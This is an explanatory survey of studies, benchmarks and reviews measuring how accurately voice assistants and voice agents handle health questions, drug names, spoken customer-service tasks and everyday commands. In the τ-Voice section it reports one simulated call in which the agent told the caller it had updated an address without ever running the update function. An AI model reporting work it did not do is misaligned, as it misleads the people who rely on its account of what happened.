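Palanica, Thommandram and colleagues (2019), in *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?*, tested whether assistants could recognize the names of the 50 drugs most often dispensed in the United States. The researchers worked at Klick, a health-technology company in Toronto, and recruited 46 of its employees to read out requests such as "Tell me about acetaminophen", using each drug's brand name and generic name. Thirty-four had the accent of Toronto and southern Ontario. Of the other twelve,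 four had British accents, three Spanish or Filipino, two African, two Eastern European and one Chinese.

The team played recordings of the speakers to an Amazon Echo, an iPhone 6 and a Samsung phone running Google Assistant, so each assistant heard the same 4,600 clips. The team counted a reply as accurate if it was about the right drug, and did not judge the quality of the information. All three assistants also recognized recordings of three easy questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", from all 46 speakers, so poor recordings are unlikely to explain the failures on drug names.

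Two years later Palanica and Fossat (2021), in *Medication Name Comprehension of Intelligent Virtual Assistants*, played the same recordings to newer devices.

| Drug names recognized | Google Assistant | Siri | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand names, first study | 91.8% | 58.5% | 54.6% |
| Generic names, first study | 84.3% | 51.2% | 45.5% |
| Generic names, first study, perfect pronunciations only | 95.5% | 73.7% | 66.7% |
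| Brand names, repeat | 86.0% | 78.4% | 64.2% |
| Generic names, repeat | 85.1% | 75.0% | 66.7% |

Generic drug names are hard to say, and the speakers pronounced only 55.6% of them perfectly. Mispronunciation explains only part of the failure rate, since Siri still missed about a quarter of the perfectly pronounced names and Alexa about a third. The researchers could identify every name by ear, although they knew which drugs were on the list. Alexa had particular trouble when speakers paused between syllables, and could transcribe atorvastatin as "a tour of staten" and meloxicam as "my lock's a cam".

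In the first study, Alexa and Siri recognized more names spoken in a Canadian accent than in other accents. The rates were 53.0% and 41.7% for Alexa, and 57.0% and 48.8% for Siri. Google Assistant's gap was under four points and could easily be chance. Only twelve speakers had other accents, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Alexa's gap runs from about 4 to 19 points, and the test can't show which accents lowered recognition.

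The ranking of Siri and Alexa also depends on whether unanswered names count as errors. Siri and Google Assistant always gave an answer, so every name they failed to recognize produced an irrelevant one. Alexa gave no answer for 19.1% of the generic names. Its accuracy on the names it did answer was 56%, higher than Siri's 51%.

The repeat study is better evidence of change over time than Loup's yearly rounds, because it used the same recordings. Siri gained about 20 points on brand names and 24 on generic names, and Alexa gained about 10 and 21. The accent gap was no longer statistically significant for any assistant. Palanica and Fossat credit better software, but they had also replaced all three devices, so different microphones may have contributed.

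Google Assistant's score on brand names fell by almost six points when it was retested on the same clips. The researchers suggest that it had become more sensitive to exact pronunciation, so it mistook slightly mispronounced brand names for ordinary words, such as Singulair for "singular". They also suggest that its score on generic names may have reached a ceiling. Unclear recordings would not explain such a ceiling, because human listeners had recognized every name in them.

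### Fourteen questions about postpartum depression

In *Clinical Advice by Voice Assistants on Postpartum Depression*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2021) also judged the advice itself. In February 2020, they tested four assistants on phones reset to factory settings by playing them one woman's recording of 14 questions from a patient guide published by the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists.

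Two physicians compared each reply with the college's own answer. They checked whether the reply centered on the patient, used plain language and, where relevant, explained when to seek medical help. A reply passed only if it had every one of these qualities that the college's answer had. Cortana's description of antidepressants was accurate but failed because it focused too much on their chemistry.

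| Out of 14 questions | Siri | Google Assistant | Cortana | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized | 14 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Answered aloud | 5 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Clinically appropriate | 2 (14%) | 3 (21%) | 3 (21%) | 4 (29%) |
| Published 95% interval for the last figure | 0–32.6% | 0–42.9% | 0–42.9% | 5.9–52.2% |

The more questions an assistant recognized, the fewer appropriate answers it gave. Siri recognized every question but gave the fewest appropriate answers, while Alexa recognized the fewest questions and gave the largest number of appropriate answers. But none of the differences between assistants was statistically significant, and the intervals in the last row show why.

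As with Loup's scores, the intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of each share. Siri's lower limit is therefore −4%, which Yang and colleagues report as zero. Siri's true rate can't be zero, because Siri gave two appropriate answers. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 4% to 40% for Siri and from 12% to 55% for Alexa. Alexa could be several times as good as Siri at giving appropriate answers, or considerably worse. If the true rates were 14% and 29%, a test would need about 125 questions per assistant to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

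The paper gives the result for every question, so readers can run the paired test that Loup's published totals don't allow. Siri answered two questions correctly and Alexa answered four others. If the two were equally good, six such questions would split at least as unevenly as four to two about 69% of the time. The audit is therefore almost no evidence that Alexa was better than Siri, but it is good evidence that all four assistants were poor, since even the top of Alexa's interval is only a little above half.

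For nine of the 14 questions, at least one assistant gave appropriate advice. Yang and colleagues infer from this that the companies could double or triple their scores by working together. But only 12 of the 56 results were appropriate, so a user who tried all four assistants would still have to know which one to believe. None of the four gave an appropriate answer about when to see a health professional or what support is available. When asked how the condition is treated, Google Assistant displayed an advertisement for a luxury treatment center in Malibu.

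The two physicians agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Raters agree more easily on a yes-or-no decision against a written standard than on a general impression of quality. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, five clinicians rated chatbot answers on scales, and the reliability of a single clinician's rating was only 0.109 on a measure where 1 is perfect, so using expert raters doesn't guarantee a precise score.

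### Answering a question and answering it well

Napolitano, Barone and colleagues (2023) reported question recognition and answer quality separately in *Voice Assistants as Consultants for Male Patients with Sexual Dysfunction*. The urologists wrote 75 questions on male sexual health, and in October 2022 a man and a woman asked three smart speakers each question. Siri "recognized" 83.3% of the questions, Google Assistant 74.0% and Alexa 64.0%.

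These figures measure how often the assistants attempted an answer, because the researchers counted a question as recognized whenever the assistant gave any answer, however bad. An assistant would have received credit for mishearing a question and answering a different one, but not for transcribing the question perfectly and then saying it couldn't help.

Two of the urologists then scored the answers from 0 to 10 on seven qualities, including scientific correctness, completeness and empathy. The paper reports that quality was high in only 2 of 105 "cases", intermediate in 46 and low in 57. The assistants gave 332 answers, so these cases appear to be average scores, one for each combination of three assistants, five topics and seven qualities. An average of 5 can include both excellent and useless answers, so the share of individual answers that were good is unknown.

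The choice of qualities also lowered the result. Three of the seven were empathetic language, the authority of any source cited, and referral to other help, and 42 of their 45 averages were low. On the other four, which were relevance, correctness, completeness and clarity, only 15 of the 60 averages were low. The speakers' answers were mediocre as information and very poor in bedside manner. Both may matter to a frightened patient, but bedside manner is not a measure of whether an answer is right.

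### How the definition changes the ranking

Google Assistant answered health questions more reliably than Alexa or Siri in Bérubé, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), *Reliability of Commercial Voice Assistants' Responses to Health-Related Questions*. The researchers collected 607 questions about chronic diseases from health websites, asked medical specialists which ones patients raise, and kept 60. They played these to speakers, phones and a smart display in Zurich. Google Assistant gave an answer aloud without an error 95% of the time, Alexa 75.8% and Siri 20.8%. When Siri said it had found something on the web and showed a list of links, the team counted this as no answer, because a person who is blind or whose hands are busy can't use the list.

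The team also checked the source behind each spoken answer. Google Assistant drew on an expert source, such as a government agency or medical nonprofit, for 73.7% of its answers, Alexa for 60.4% and Siri for 8%. As shares of all questions asked, the figures were 70%, 46% and 2%. This check measured where an answer came from, not whether it was correct. An assistant can read out an irrelevant passage from an excellent website, and Bérubé and colleagues acknowledge that commercial sites and Wikipedia are sometimes right.

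*Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts* (Kocaballi, Quiroz and colleagues, 2020) reports a June 2018 test that used 30 questions and statements, some about emergencies and others about habits such as smoking. In an emergency, an appropriate reply had to recommend a professional or a service and give contact details. For the other prompts, it had to contain relevant information, and text on a screen counted. Siri on an iPhone scored highest, with appropriate replies to 63% of the prompts, while Google Assistant and Alexa scored between 30% and 43% depending on the device.

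Much of Siri's success depended on the screen. It answered 7 of the 12 lifestyle prompts appropriately on the iPhone but none on Apple's HomePod speaker. The researchers had also dropped every prompt that no assistant recognized in a pilot test, which favored the assistants as a group.

| What counted as success | Siri | Google Assistant | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer at all (Napolitano and colleagues) | 83% | 74% | 64% |
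| An error-free answer aloud (Bérubé and colleagues) | 21% | 95% | 76% |
| An answer aloud from an expert source (Bérubé and colleagues) | 2% | 70% | 46% |
| Appropriate help, aloud or on screen (Kocaballi and colleagues) | 63% on iPhone | 30–43% | 30–43% |
| The qualities of a medical college's answer (Yang and colleagues) | 14% | 21% | 29% |

Each assistant comes first in at least one row. The definition can't be the only reason the ranking changes, because the audits also differ in topic, date and device. Siri answered 83% of the questions in one test on a HomePod mini and 22% in another on the same model. The 20 months between the tests may explain some of that difference. Audits in which a single set of replies supports more than one ranking give clearer evidence of the definition's effect.

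*Evaluating Smart Assistant Responses for Accuracy and Misinformation Regarding Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* (Ferrand, Hockensmith and colleagues, 2020) reports how voice assistants answered ten questions about the HPV vaccine, which prevents infections that can cause cervical cancer. The researchers counted each search result on the first screen as a separate response. Of these responses, 26 of Siri's 36 were accurate (72%), as were 4 of Alexa's 6 (67%) and 33 of Cortana's 61 (54%). Siri had the highest share, but the paper concludes that Alexa was the most reliable. All of Alexa's responses offered evidence and none contained misinformation, whereas 2 of Siri's and 16 of Cortana's contained misinformation.

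Neither ranking shows how often a person would have been left without help. Alexa gave at most one response per question, so its four accurate responses covered 40% of the ten questions. Google Assistant answered none of the ten and would have ranked last in a count based on all the questions, but the researchers excluded it from the comparison.

A test with members of the public shows the trade-off between helping and harming most clearly. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) gave people medication and emergency problems to solve with an assistant, then assessed whether acting on what they learned could hurt a patient. People using Alexa failed to complete 91.9% of their tasks, compared with 22.4% for Siri. But acting on the results could have caused harm in only 1.4% of the tasks with Alexa,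 compared with 20.9% with Siri, and two-thirds of the potentially harmful Siri cases could have been fatal.

Siri did far better than Alexa on the first measure but far worse on the second. Alexa was safer mostly because people completed so few tasks with it. Of the 11 tasks completed with Alexa, 2 (18%) could have led to harm, compared with 27 of the 100 (27%) completed with Siri. With only 11 Alexa tasks, this difference could easily be due to chance.

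### Repetition, rewording and the newer models

Most of these audits scored one reply per question, which was less of a problem for the older assistants than it would be now. Bérubé and colleagues later asked each assistant six of their questions ten times each, and neither the spoken answers nor the sources changed. Other teams got varying answers. In June 2018, for example, Samsung's assistant, Bixby, answered "I feel depressed" in four different ways.

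Rewording prompts reduced the share of appropriate replies more than repeating them did. When Kocaballi and colleagues reworded nine prompts from an earlier study, the share fell from 55% to 38%. Seven of the eight assistants they tested responded appropriately to "I was raped", but only four did so to "Someone raped me". This may be because companies had written replies for particular phrases after the earlier study drew attention to them, but the test can't confirm it.

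Murk, Goralnick and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison between voice assistants and a language model in *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*. In February 2023 they made eight spoken requests about cardiopulmonary resuscitation to each of four older assistants. Only 4 of the 32 replies gave instructions aloud, and only 9 suggested calling emergency services. ChatGPT, given the same requests in writing, gave instructions for six of the eight. It had no voice at the time, so someone helping a patient would have had to type the question and read the reply.

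No published health audit appears to have tested Alexa+, Gemini for Home or Siri AI. Recent audits have tested chatbots with typed questions instead. HealthDay (2026) reports on one in the journal BMJ Open, where two experts judged 49.6% of answers from five chatbots problematic. The questions were on subjects prone to misinformation, and the researchers collected the answers in February 2025, so the figure does not cover ordinary health questions or current models.

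Luo, Cao and Ding (2026), in *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, tested newer models in July 2026, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, using standard scales for the quality of patient information. But Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* that higher scores on such scales do not prove that answers are more factually accurate.

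Results for a chatbot may not apply to a smart speaker that uses a related model. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to the ChatGPT website and to the programming interface that most researchers use, selecting the same model in both. With GPT-5.3, answers averaged 377 words on the website and 268 through the interface, and the website's answers more often included a request for more information. With GPT-5.4, such requests were more common through the interface. A home assistant adds its own instructions and has to keep its answers short enough to listen to, so it could differ from the chatbot at least as much.

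The researchers also asked each question three times under each set of conditions. With GPT-5.3, two answers to the same question under the same conditions shared, on average, about 65% of the medical points they added, such as possible diagnoses and recommended tests. When GPT-5.4 searched the web, repeated answers shared only 17 to 18% of their cited pages. An auditor who asks a question once therefore marks only one of several possible answers. These differences don't mean that the answers were wrong, since two good doctors might also mention different things.

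Pu and colleagues also tried ChatGPT's health mode, which is meant to switch on when someone asks a personal health question. They selected it by hand for all 50 questions, but it switched on for only 42. The other eight were all about somebody else's health.

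## Benchmarks that repeat the same spoken task

Most of the tests above scored one reply per question. Some newer benchmarks give a voice agent the same spoken task three or five times to measure its consistency. Alongside the average, they report pass^k, the share of tasks that succeed on all k tries. The agents are mostly customer-service programs built on models that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer to developers. None of the benchmarks below tested Siri, Alexa or Google's consumer assistants.

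### A simulated caller and a database

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle and correcting an address, and writes what the customer says. A speech synthesizer turns the words into audio, and the software can add street noise, coughs or gaps in the phone signal. The voice agent being tested replies aloud and calls functions that change the records of a shop, an airline or a phone company.

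When the call ends, a program compares the database with the records that a correct call would have produced, so an agent that sounds competent still fails if the records don't match. In one simulation, the agent told the caller that it had updated a shipping address, but it had never run the function that updates addresses.

GPT-5 completed 85% of the 278 tasks in text. Three speech-to-speech systems from late 2025 and early 2026 completed 31% to 51% with clear American speech, and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. Their main obstacle was the login, where they often failed to take down a name or email address correctly, even when the caller spelled it. They could do nothing else until they had logged the caller in.

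Simulated callers make mistakes too. Two people reviewed 91 failed calls from τ-Voice and traced 14 of them to the caller. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a similar benchmark, excludes 402 of its 4,200 calls because of faults in the benchmark. But simulated callers are also more patient than real people and have perfect memories, which probably raises the agents' scores.

### What carries over to a home assistant

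The percentages from these benchmarks don't carry over to consumer assistants such as Siri and Alexa. The tested agents work with phone-quality audio, follow company rules and often have to complete several steps, whereas setting a timer takes one. A home assistant can also compare what it hears with the household's own list of lights or contacts. The consumer products also have their own models and instructions. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested Nova 2 Sonic, a speech model that Amazon offers to developers, but that model's score does not measure Alexa+.

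The kinds of error are more likely to carry over to voice assistants. An assistant that sets an alarm also has to turn speech into an exact value and put it in a function call. If the assistant uses a language model, its results can vary from one try to the next.

### Taking down one name, date or number

Ray and Barres (2026), in *Tau-Elicitation*, isolated the step that had blocked many calls in τ-Voice. In each of the 200 main tasks, a customer record lacks one item, such as an email address. The agent has to ask for the item and enter it once, and only an exact match counts. The simulated caller spells the item accurately on request and corrects the agent if it reads back a mistake. A text version of the agent passed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty comes from the speech.

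The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Under ordinary conditions, the agents correctly recorded 64.0% of easy items and 44.3% of hard ones, such as rarer names and codes that are longer or easier to confuse.

In these runs, the researchers told the agent that the record had to be exactly right and suggested checking letter by letter when unsure, but let the agent decide when to check. They then replaced this advice with a fixed procedure, which they call a scaffold. The agent had to ask for the item, have the caller spell it or read it back, get a confirmation, correct any error and only then submit. Accuracy rose to 87.3% on easy items and 71.3% on hard ones.

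Without the scaffold, the agents' first attempt at an item was wrong 42% to 69% of the time, depending on the model. OpenAI's and Google's models checked about two-thirds of their wrong entries, but also half of their correct ones, so they had only a limited ability to detect when they had misheard. Agents corrected only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked, because they often repeated the mistake or produced a new wrong value.

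The scaffold added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. That delay is reasonable when the item is a patient's medication, but few people would wait that long to set a kitchen timer.

Ray and Barres also ran every task under three conditions: ordinary, noisy, and with interruptions and restarts. The table gives the share of items that agents without the scaffold recorded correctly under all three conditions. Each row covers 20 items and three systems.

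| Type of item | Correct in all three conditions |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| Times | 43% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Codes, such as vehicle identification numbers | 25% |
| Property names | 18% |
| Street addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Coined names | 3% |
| Medications | 2% |

The medication figure is one success in 60. The older assistants did much better on drug names in the 2019 recordings test, but they only had to find the right drug, while the agents in Tau-Elicitation had to spell its name for a record. The agents also had no list of real drugs to match against. A pharmacy's system would have such a list and might do much better.

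Agents did best on dates, times and phone numbers, probably because these follow fixed formats that rule out most mishearings. Alarms and calls also require these items. But agents failed on more than half of the clock times in at least one condition.

Errors add up when an agent has to collect several items in one call. With three items, agents got each one right 75% of the time but all three right in only 53% of calls. When ordinary software checked each item on entry and let the agent try again, success on calls with several items rose from 64% to 82%.

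### Accuracy and experience scored separately

In EVA-Bench, published in May 2026, Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 systems five times on each of 213 scenarios from airline customer service, healthcare staff administration and office IT support. Software checked every call for errors by the simulated caller and reran the faulty calls. In a sample of four systems, 12% of calls were faulty.

A call passes on accuracy only if the database ends up exactly right, the agent stays within its instructions and the facts it was given, and it pronounces details such as confirmation codes correctly. The call passes on experience if the agent speaks at the right moments, keeps the conversation moving and is brief enough to follow by ear.

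No system passed more than half of its calls on both measures. GPT-Realtime-1.5, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI, came closest, with 47% on accuracy and 57% on experience. The most accurate system, a chain of a speech recognizer, the language model GPT-5.4 and a speech synthesizer, passed 50% of calls on accuracy but fewer than 1% on experience. The three most accurate chains took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to look something up.

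Speech-to-speech systems scored 0.82 to 0.83 out of 1 for timing, while the chains scored 0.28 to 0.58. When the caller spoke with a French accent, the chains completed 10 percentage points fewer tasks on average, while no speech-to-speech system became significantly less accurate. With café noise added to the accent, the chains lost 19 points and the speech-to-speech systems lost no more than five. The comparison covers only seven chains and three speech-to-speech systems, and it used a single synthetic voice for the accent.

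Among the seven chains, those that transcribed names, codes and other key details more accurately also completed more tasks. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With seven systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.99, so the link is real but its strength is uncertain. The correlation also doesn't prove that better transcription alone would fix the failures. Two of the chains used the same recognizer, Nova-3, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of its tasks and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%.

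Language models produced parts of both scores, and they judge some things better than others. Bogavelli and colleagues found that their language-model judges agreed with trained linguists about as well as the linguists agreed with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared people's scores with those of two language models on 242 conversations. The people and the models gave similar scores for how efficiently a conversation used its turns, but on phone-company calls the people's safety scores were three to six times as high as the models'. Software calculates the timing result in EVA-Bench from the recordings, without a judge.

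DuplexWorld found an even larger gap between conversational skill and task completion. Nova 2 Sonic was the best of five systems at ignoring sounds not meant for it and took turns better than two of its rivals, but it completed only about 1% of its tasks. In most calls it did less than the task required. All five systems ran through the same connecting software at default settings, so the set-up may explain part of Nova 2 Sonic's low completion rate. The five systems also sounded about equally clear, though the one that completed the most tasks finished 49% of them.

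### Correcting the wording of a command

Some spoken commands fail even when the software recognizes every word. Apple's Voice Control, an accessibility feature separate from Siri, lets people operate a Mac or iPhone by speech. Much like the older assistants, it requires fixed phrases. For example, it accepts "delete that" but not "remove that".

In *VoiceAlign*, Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah (2026) asked 16 people to correct 20 short texts with Voice Control, making each of four kinds of edit five times. Their commands failed 26.9% of the time. About a third of the failures occurred because the speaker paused too long, and slightly more because the wording was wrong. The rest were recognition errors.

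The researchers then built VoiceAlign, a layer that corrects spoken commands before they reach Voice Control. It waits for three seconds of silence before treating a command as finished, whereas Voice Control allows pauses of only one or two seconds between parts of a command. A language model rewrites the command in the required form, and a synthetic voice speaks the result to Voice Control through a virtual audio channel. Twelve people made the same edits using VoiceAlign, and 13.7% of their commands failed.

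The layer did not reduce recognition errors, which went from about 8% to 10% of all commands. Failures from pausing fell from about 9% to zero, and failures from wording fell from about 10% to 3%. A language model can repair a badly phrased command only if the recognizer has passed it the right words.

The two percentages give only a rough measure of the improvement because they come from separate groups, and the second group also saw a live transcript and suggestions on the screen, which may have helped on their own. The rewriting could take two or three seconds, though a small model running on the user's computer later cut this to a fifth of a second.

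### One success and repeated success

The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time is large in every spoken benchmark that measured it. The table also includes CAR-bench, a typed test of an in-car assistant, with results for the language model GLM-5.2 from *TRACE* (2026). The Tau-Elicitation results come from a separate experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, following the scaffold, tried all 200 tasks three times under ordinary conditions.

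| Test and system | Tries per task | Average single try | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-Elicitation, GPT-Realtime-2 | 3 | 76% | 95% | 52% |
| DuplexWorld, GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 3 | 43% | 66% | 21% |
| EVA-Bench accuracy, GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 5 | 47% | 71% | 28% |
| CAR-bench, GLM-5.2 (typed) | 3 | 72% | 83% | 63% |

The last figure for EVA-Bench is slightly higher than it would be if only scenarios that passed all five times counted. Bogavelli and colleagues raise each scenario's success rate to the fifth power, so a scenario that passed four times out of five contributes 0.8^5, or about 0.33, instead of zero.

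GPT-Realtime-2 scored 74.5%, 75.5% and 77.0% on the three runs of the Tau-Elicitation experiment, but its results on individual tasks were much less stable. Of the 200 tasks, it completed 103 every time, failed 11 every time and had mixed results on the other 86. Most of its errors were random, since 113 of the 146 failures were on tasks that it completed on another run.

In the other three rows, more than half of the failures were on tasks that the system failed on every try. Those tests include tasks that the system may be unable to do. Tau-Elicitation requires one item at a time and the text agent could do all of it, so less of it was beyond the system's ability.

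Changing the conditions caused more failures than repeating the call. When Ray and Barres replaced two of the three ordinary runs with one noisy run and one with interruptions, the number of tasks that succeeded in all three runs fell from 103 to 77.

### Easy questions for the strongest models

The voice models in these benchmarks are weaker than the best language models of late 2026, so their failure rates don't show how reliable a future assistant could be. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy. The models read the questions instead of hearing them, and more than half of the questions come with a picture.

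The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants that change details such as the names or the arrangement of a picture. The variants may have different answers, but they require the same skill. Every model answered each question six times, and the researchers used these runs to estimate its chance of being right four times out of four.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and 94% to 97.5% of the time when they had to answer the same question correctly four times. The average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly, four times each.

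Repetition alone therefore lowered these five models' scores by little more than one point on average. Most of the drop came from adding the variants, and it was about as large as if the variants had been unrelated questions. A model that gets one question right on all four tries 95.5% of the time, the average for the five, would do the same on four unrelated questions about 83% of the time. Failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the next. Siri's Super Bowl answers had shown a similar weakness.

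The leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and 97.5% of the time on four in a row, so if it missed a question once, it would almost always miss it again. Weaker models were less consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the lowest-scoring of the 18, scored 69% on one try, 53% on four in a row, and 19% for whole families.

These rates don't estimate how often a model fails on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had got it wrong. That makes the set harder than a random sample of easy questions. Errors in reading pictures also made up 73% of the wrong answers, and a smart speaker without a camera wouldn't be given pictures to read. On the question families without pictures, the top nine models got everything right 83% to 97% of the time.

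People working with only pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The researchers didn't give them the variants or ask them any question twice, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86%.

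## Reviews and user reports of the assistants rebuilt on language models

The benchmarks above tested models that companies offer to developers, not the assistants in people's homes. Most of the public evidence about Alexa+, Gemini for Home and Siri AI comes from journalists who tried them and owners who complained about them. Their reports are based on real use and include faults that a simulated caller would never run into. But few of the reports include counts, so they rarely show how often an assistant fails.

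### How reviewers test an assistant

A typical review gives an assistant five to ten requests, usually once each, and compares its replies with a rival's. *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions* (Grabham, 2026) used this format in July. TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone* gave Siri AI five jobs that its author normally gave to ChatGPT's voice mode, and the author was pleasantly surprised. The scores in such reviews mostly reflect the reviewer's preferences, which may help readers who want the same things from an assistant but don't measure accuracy.

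Marking each reply right or wrong would not help much with so few requests. On ten questions, one assistant has to get at least six more right than the other before the difference passes the usual 5% threshold in a paired test. No result on five tasks can pass, because if chance alone decided which of two equally good assistants won each task, one of them would win all five about 6% of the time.

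Short tests are even worse at finding intermittent faults. The table shows the chance that a tester sees a fault at least once, assuming each try is independent.

| How often the command fails | Tried once | Tried daily for 30 days | Tried daily for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 10% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 time in 50 | 2% | 45% | 84% |
| 1 time in 100 | 1% | 26% | 60% |

Even a reviewer who tries ten different commands has an 82% chance of seeing no failures if each command fails one time in 50.

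Many reviewers also test unfinished software. Apple released Siri AI to developers in June 2026, three months before the public got it, and most of the early reviews used that version. Faults in a beta may be fixed before release. Reviews of the public release only partly avoid this problem, because Apple still called Siri AI a beta in September. According to Ars Technica, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)*, users can opt out and return to the old version, which Apple now calls Siri Classic.

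Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, is best known for laboratory tests of household products, but its *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* is an account of daily life with the assistant. The writer, Daniel Wroclawski, got access to Alexa+ in October 2025 and used it with his family, mostly on one Echo Show 15, a speaker with a screen. He gives no count of requests or failures, but he used the assistant long enough to see its behavior change.

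### Siri AI

Nine days after Apple presented Siri AI, Jones (2026), in *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims*, repeated three demonstrations from the company's keynote, using questions based on Jones's personal information. Nearly all of the results were as good as Apple's examples. The test was useful because a company can prepare the messages and calendar entries for its own demonstration, but Apple had no control over what was on Jones's phone. However, Apple's engineers knew which requests the keynote would feature and had a strong reason to get those working first, so the result is weaker evidence about requests that Apple didn't show.

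Bhutani (2026), in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, devised a task in which the assistant had to find a text message from an acquaintance recommending a restaurant, check whether the restaurant would be open and help arrange lunch. Siri AI found the name, looked up the opening hours and drafted an email to the acquaintance, all on the first try.

Gemini failed to find the message, although Bhutani had turned on its access to texts. It then failed several times to find a test invitation that Bhutani had sent by email. It got the opening hours right and wrote a reply, but in the chat instead of in an email ready to send. The exchange took about five minutes.

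Both assistants could look up public information and write an email, but only Siri AI found the private message. Bhutani reports that Apple's server model runs on Google's Gemini technology, though it is not the same model as Gemini. Siri's success therefore probably had less to do with a better language model than with its ability to search an index of the user's messages and mail that the phone maintains. The comparison was with Gemini as a phone assistant, so it is not evidence about Gemini for Home, which runs on speakers and displays.

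Bhutani also asked both assistants to help plan the day. Siri AI picked out overdue tasks from an email sent by the project-management service Asana, suggested going out for lunch, and reminded Bhutani to reply to an invitation to a watch collectors' event. Bhutani was delighted, but this kind of request has no single right answer, and another person might have found the same reply intrusive or obvious.

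Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* compared the old and new versions of Siri on everyday tasks for a couple of weeks. The reviewer asked the new Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms were set around that time. Siri named the ones at 7:33 and 7:36, and when the reviewer said to turn those on as well, it did. This required Siri to remember what "those" referred to and change only those two settings. The review calls the new version a clear improvement, mainly because it follows what people say, but adds that a couple of the features Apple promoted most were still disappointing.

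Siri AI also has limits that better understanding would not remove. It can see what is on the screen but can't press buttons by itself, so it depends on a library of actions that apps make available. *The New Siri AI*, a blog post based on longer use of the beta, reports that when a request falls outside that library, Siri says it can't do it and often gives the user the steps. This disappoints people who use AI agents that operate a computer on their own, but the user at least knows that nothing has happened.

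The reviews of the finished product were mostly favorable, though they praised different things. Viticci, who relies on AI agents for his own work, had been unimpressed at first. In July, after a month with the beta, he called it a much better Siri and predicted that it would probably be a massive success (*Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, Viticci, 2026). In his September review, he still ranked Apple's models well behind those of the leading AI companies, and he would not use Siri AI instead of ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple question. For simple questions, such as an actor's age, he found its speed and short answers ideal. Its ability to act inside the apps on his phone won him over, because no other company's assistant could do this as well, even if the results weren't always perfect.

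Tsai also quotes TechCrunch's Ivan Mehta, who for years had used Siri for little more than timers and alarms but now used it repeatedly for complex requests. Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica found the new Siri so similar to Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI answers that it was hardly worth remarking on, although he thought Apple had caught up by releasing something usable. He also noticed that most requests fail when the computer is offline, so a reviewer with a good connection might never see the clusters of failures that a user with an unreliable one would.

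David Pogue ran the most extensive of these tests, trying 125 requests on the released version of Siri AI to see how often it gets things right, and he described every result. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, shares his enthusiasm and mentions some surprising successes and a few failures, several of which involved apps that Siri can't yet use fully, such as Health. Snell's summary doesn't give a total, which would be informative but not precise. Five failures in 125 requests, for example, would be a 4% failure rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 9%.

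Pogue had also used the beta all summer before he chose his requests. By then he would have learned what the assistant could do and how to ask, so a newcomer might fail more often with the same software. Snell, by contrast, had trained himself not to use the old Siri and struggled to remember the new one when he wasn't testing it, so he had fewer chances to run into intermittent faults.

The reviewers agree that Siri AI is much better than the old Siri. This is fairly strong evidence of improvement, because they tried different tasks on their own phones and several had criticized Apple's assistant for years. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because the old Siri set a low standard and Siri AI could be far better but still fail on one request in twenty.

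### Alexa+

Wroclawski wrote in his Consumer Reports review that Alexa+ understood people much better than the old Alexa. He no longer had to say "turn on the kitchen sink light", because "turn on the light over the sink" worked too. When he said the bathroom was really damp, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. It could carry out several commands given in one sentence, and it set up a routine that turned on the backyard lights if a camera detected motion at night. His five-year-old son's pauses and repeated words had often confused the old Alexa, but Alexa+ understood the boy almost every time.

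The same review lists several errors on requests with one right answer:

- Alexa+ gave the wrong day for a forecast snowstorm.
- When Wroclawski ordered an Uber, it got both his home address and his destination wrong. Asked for his home address, it gave the correct one.
- It didn't recognize a motorized curtain that he had added to the Alexa app. Weeks later it suddenly did, and the simple command then worked.
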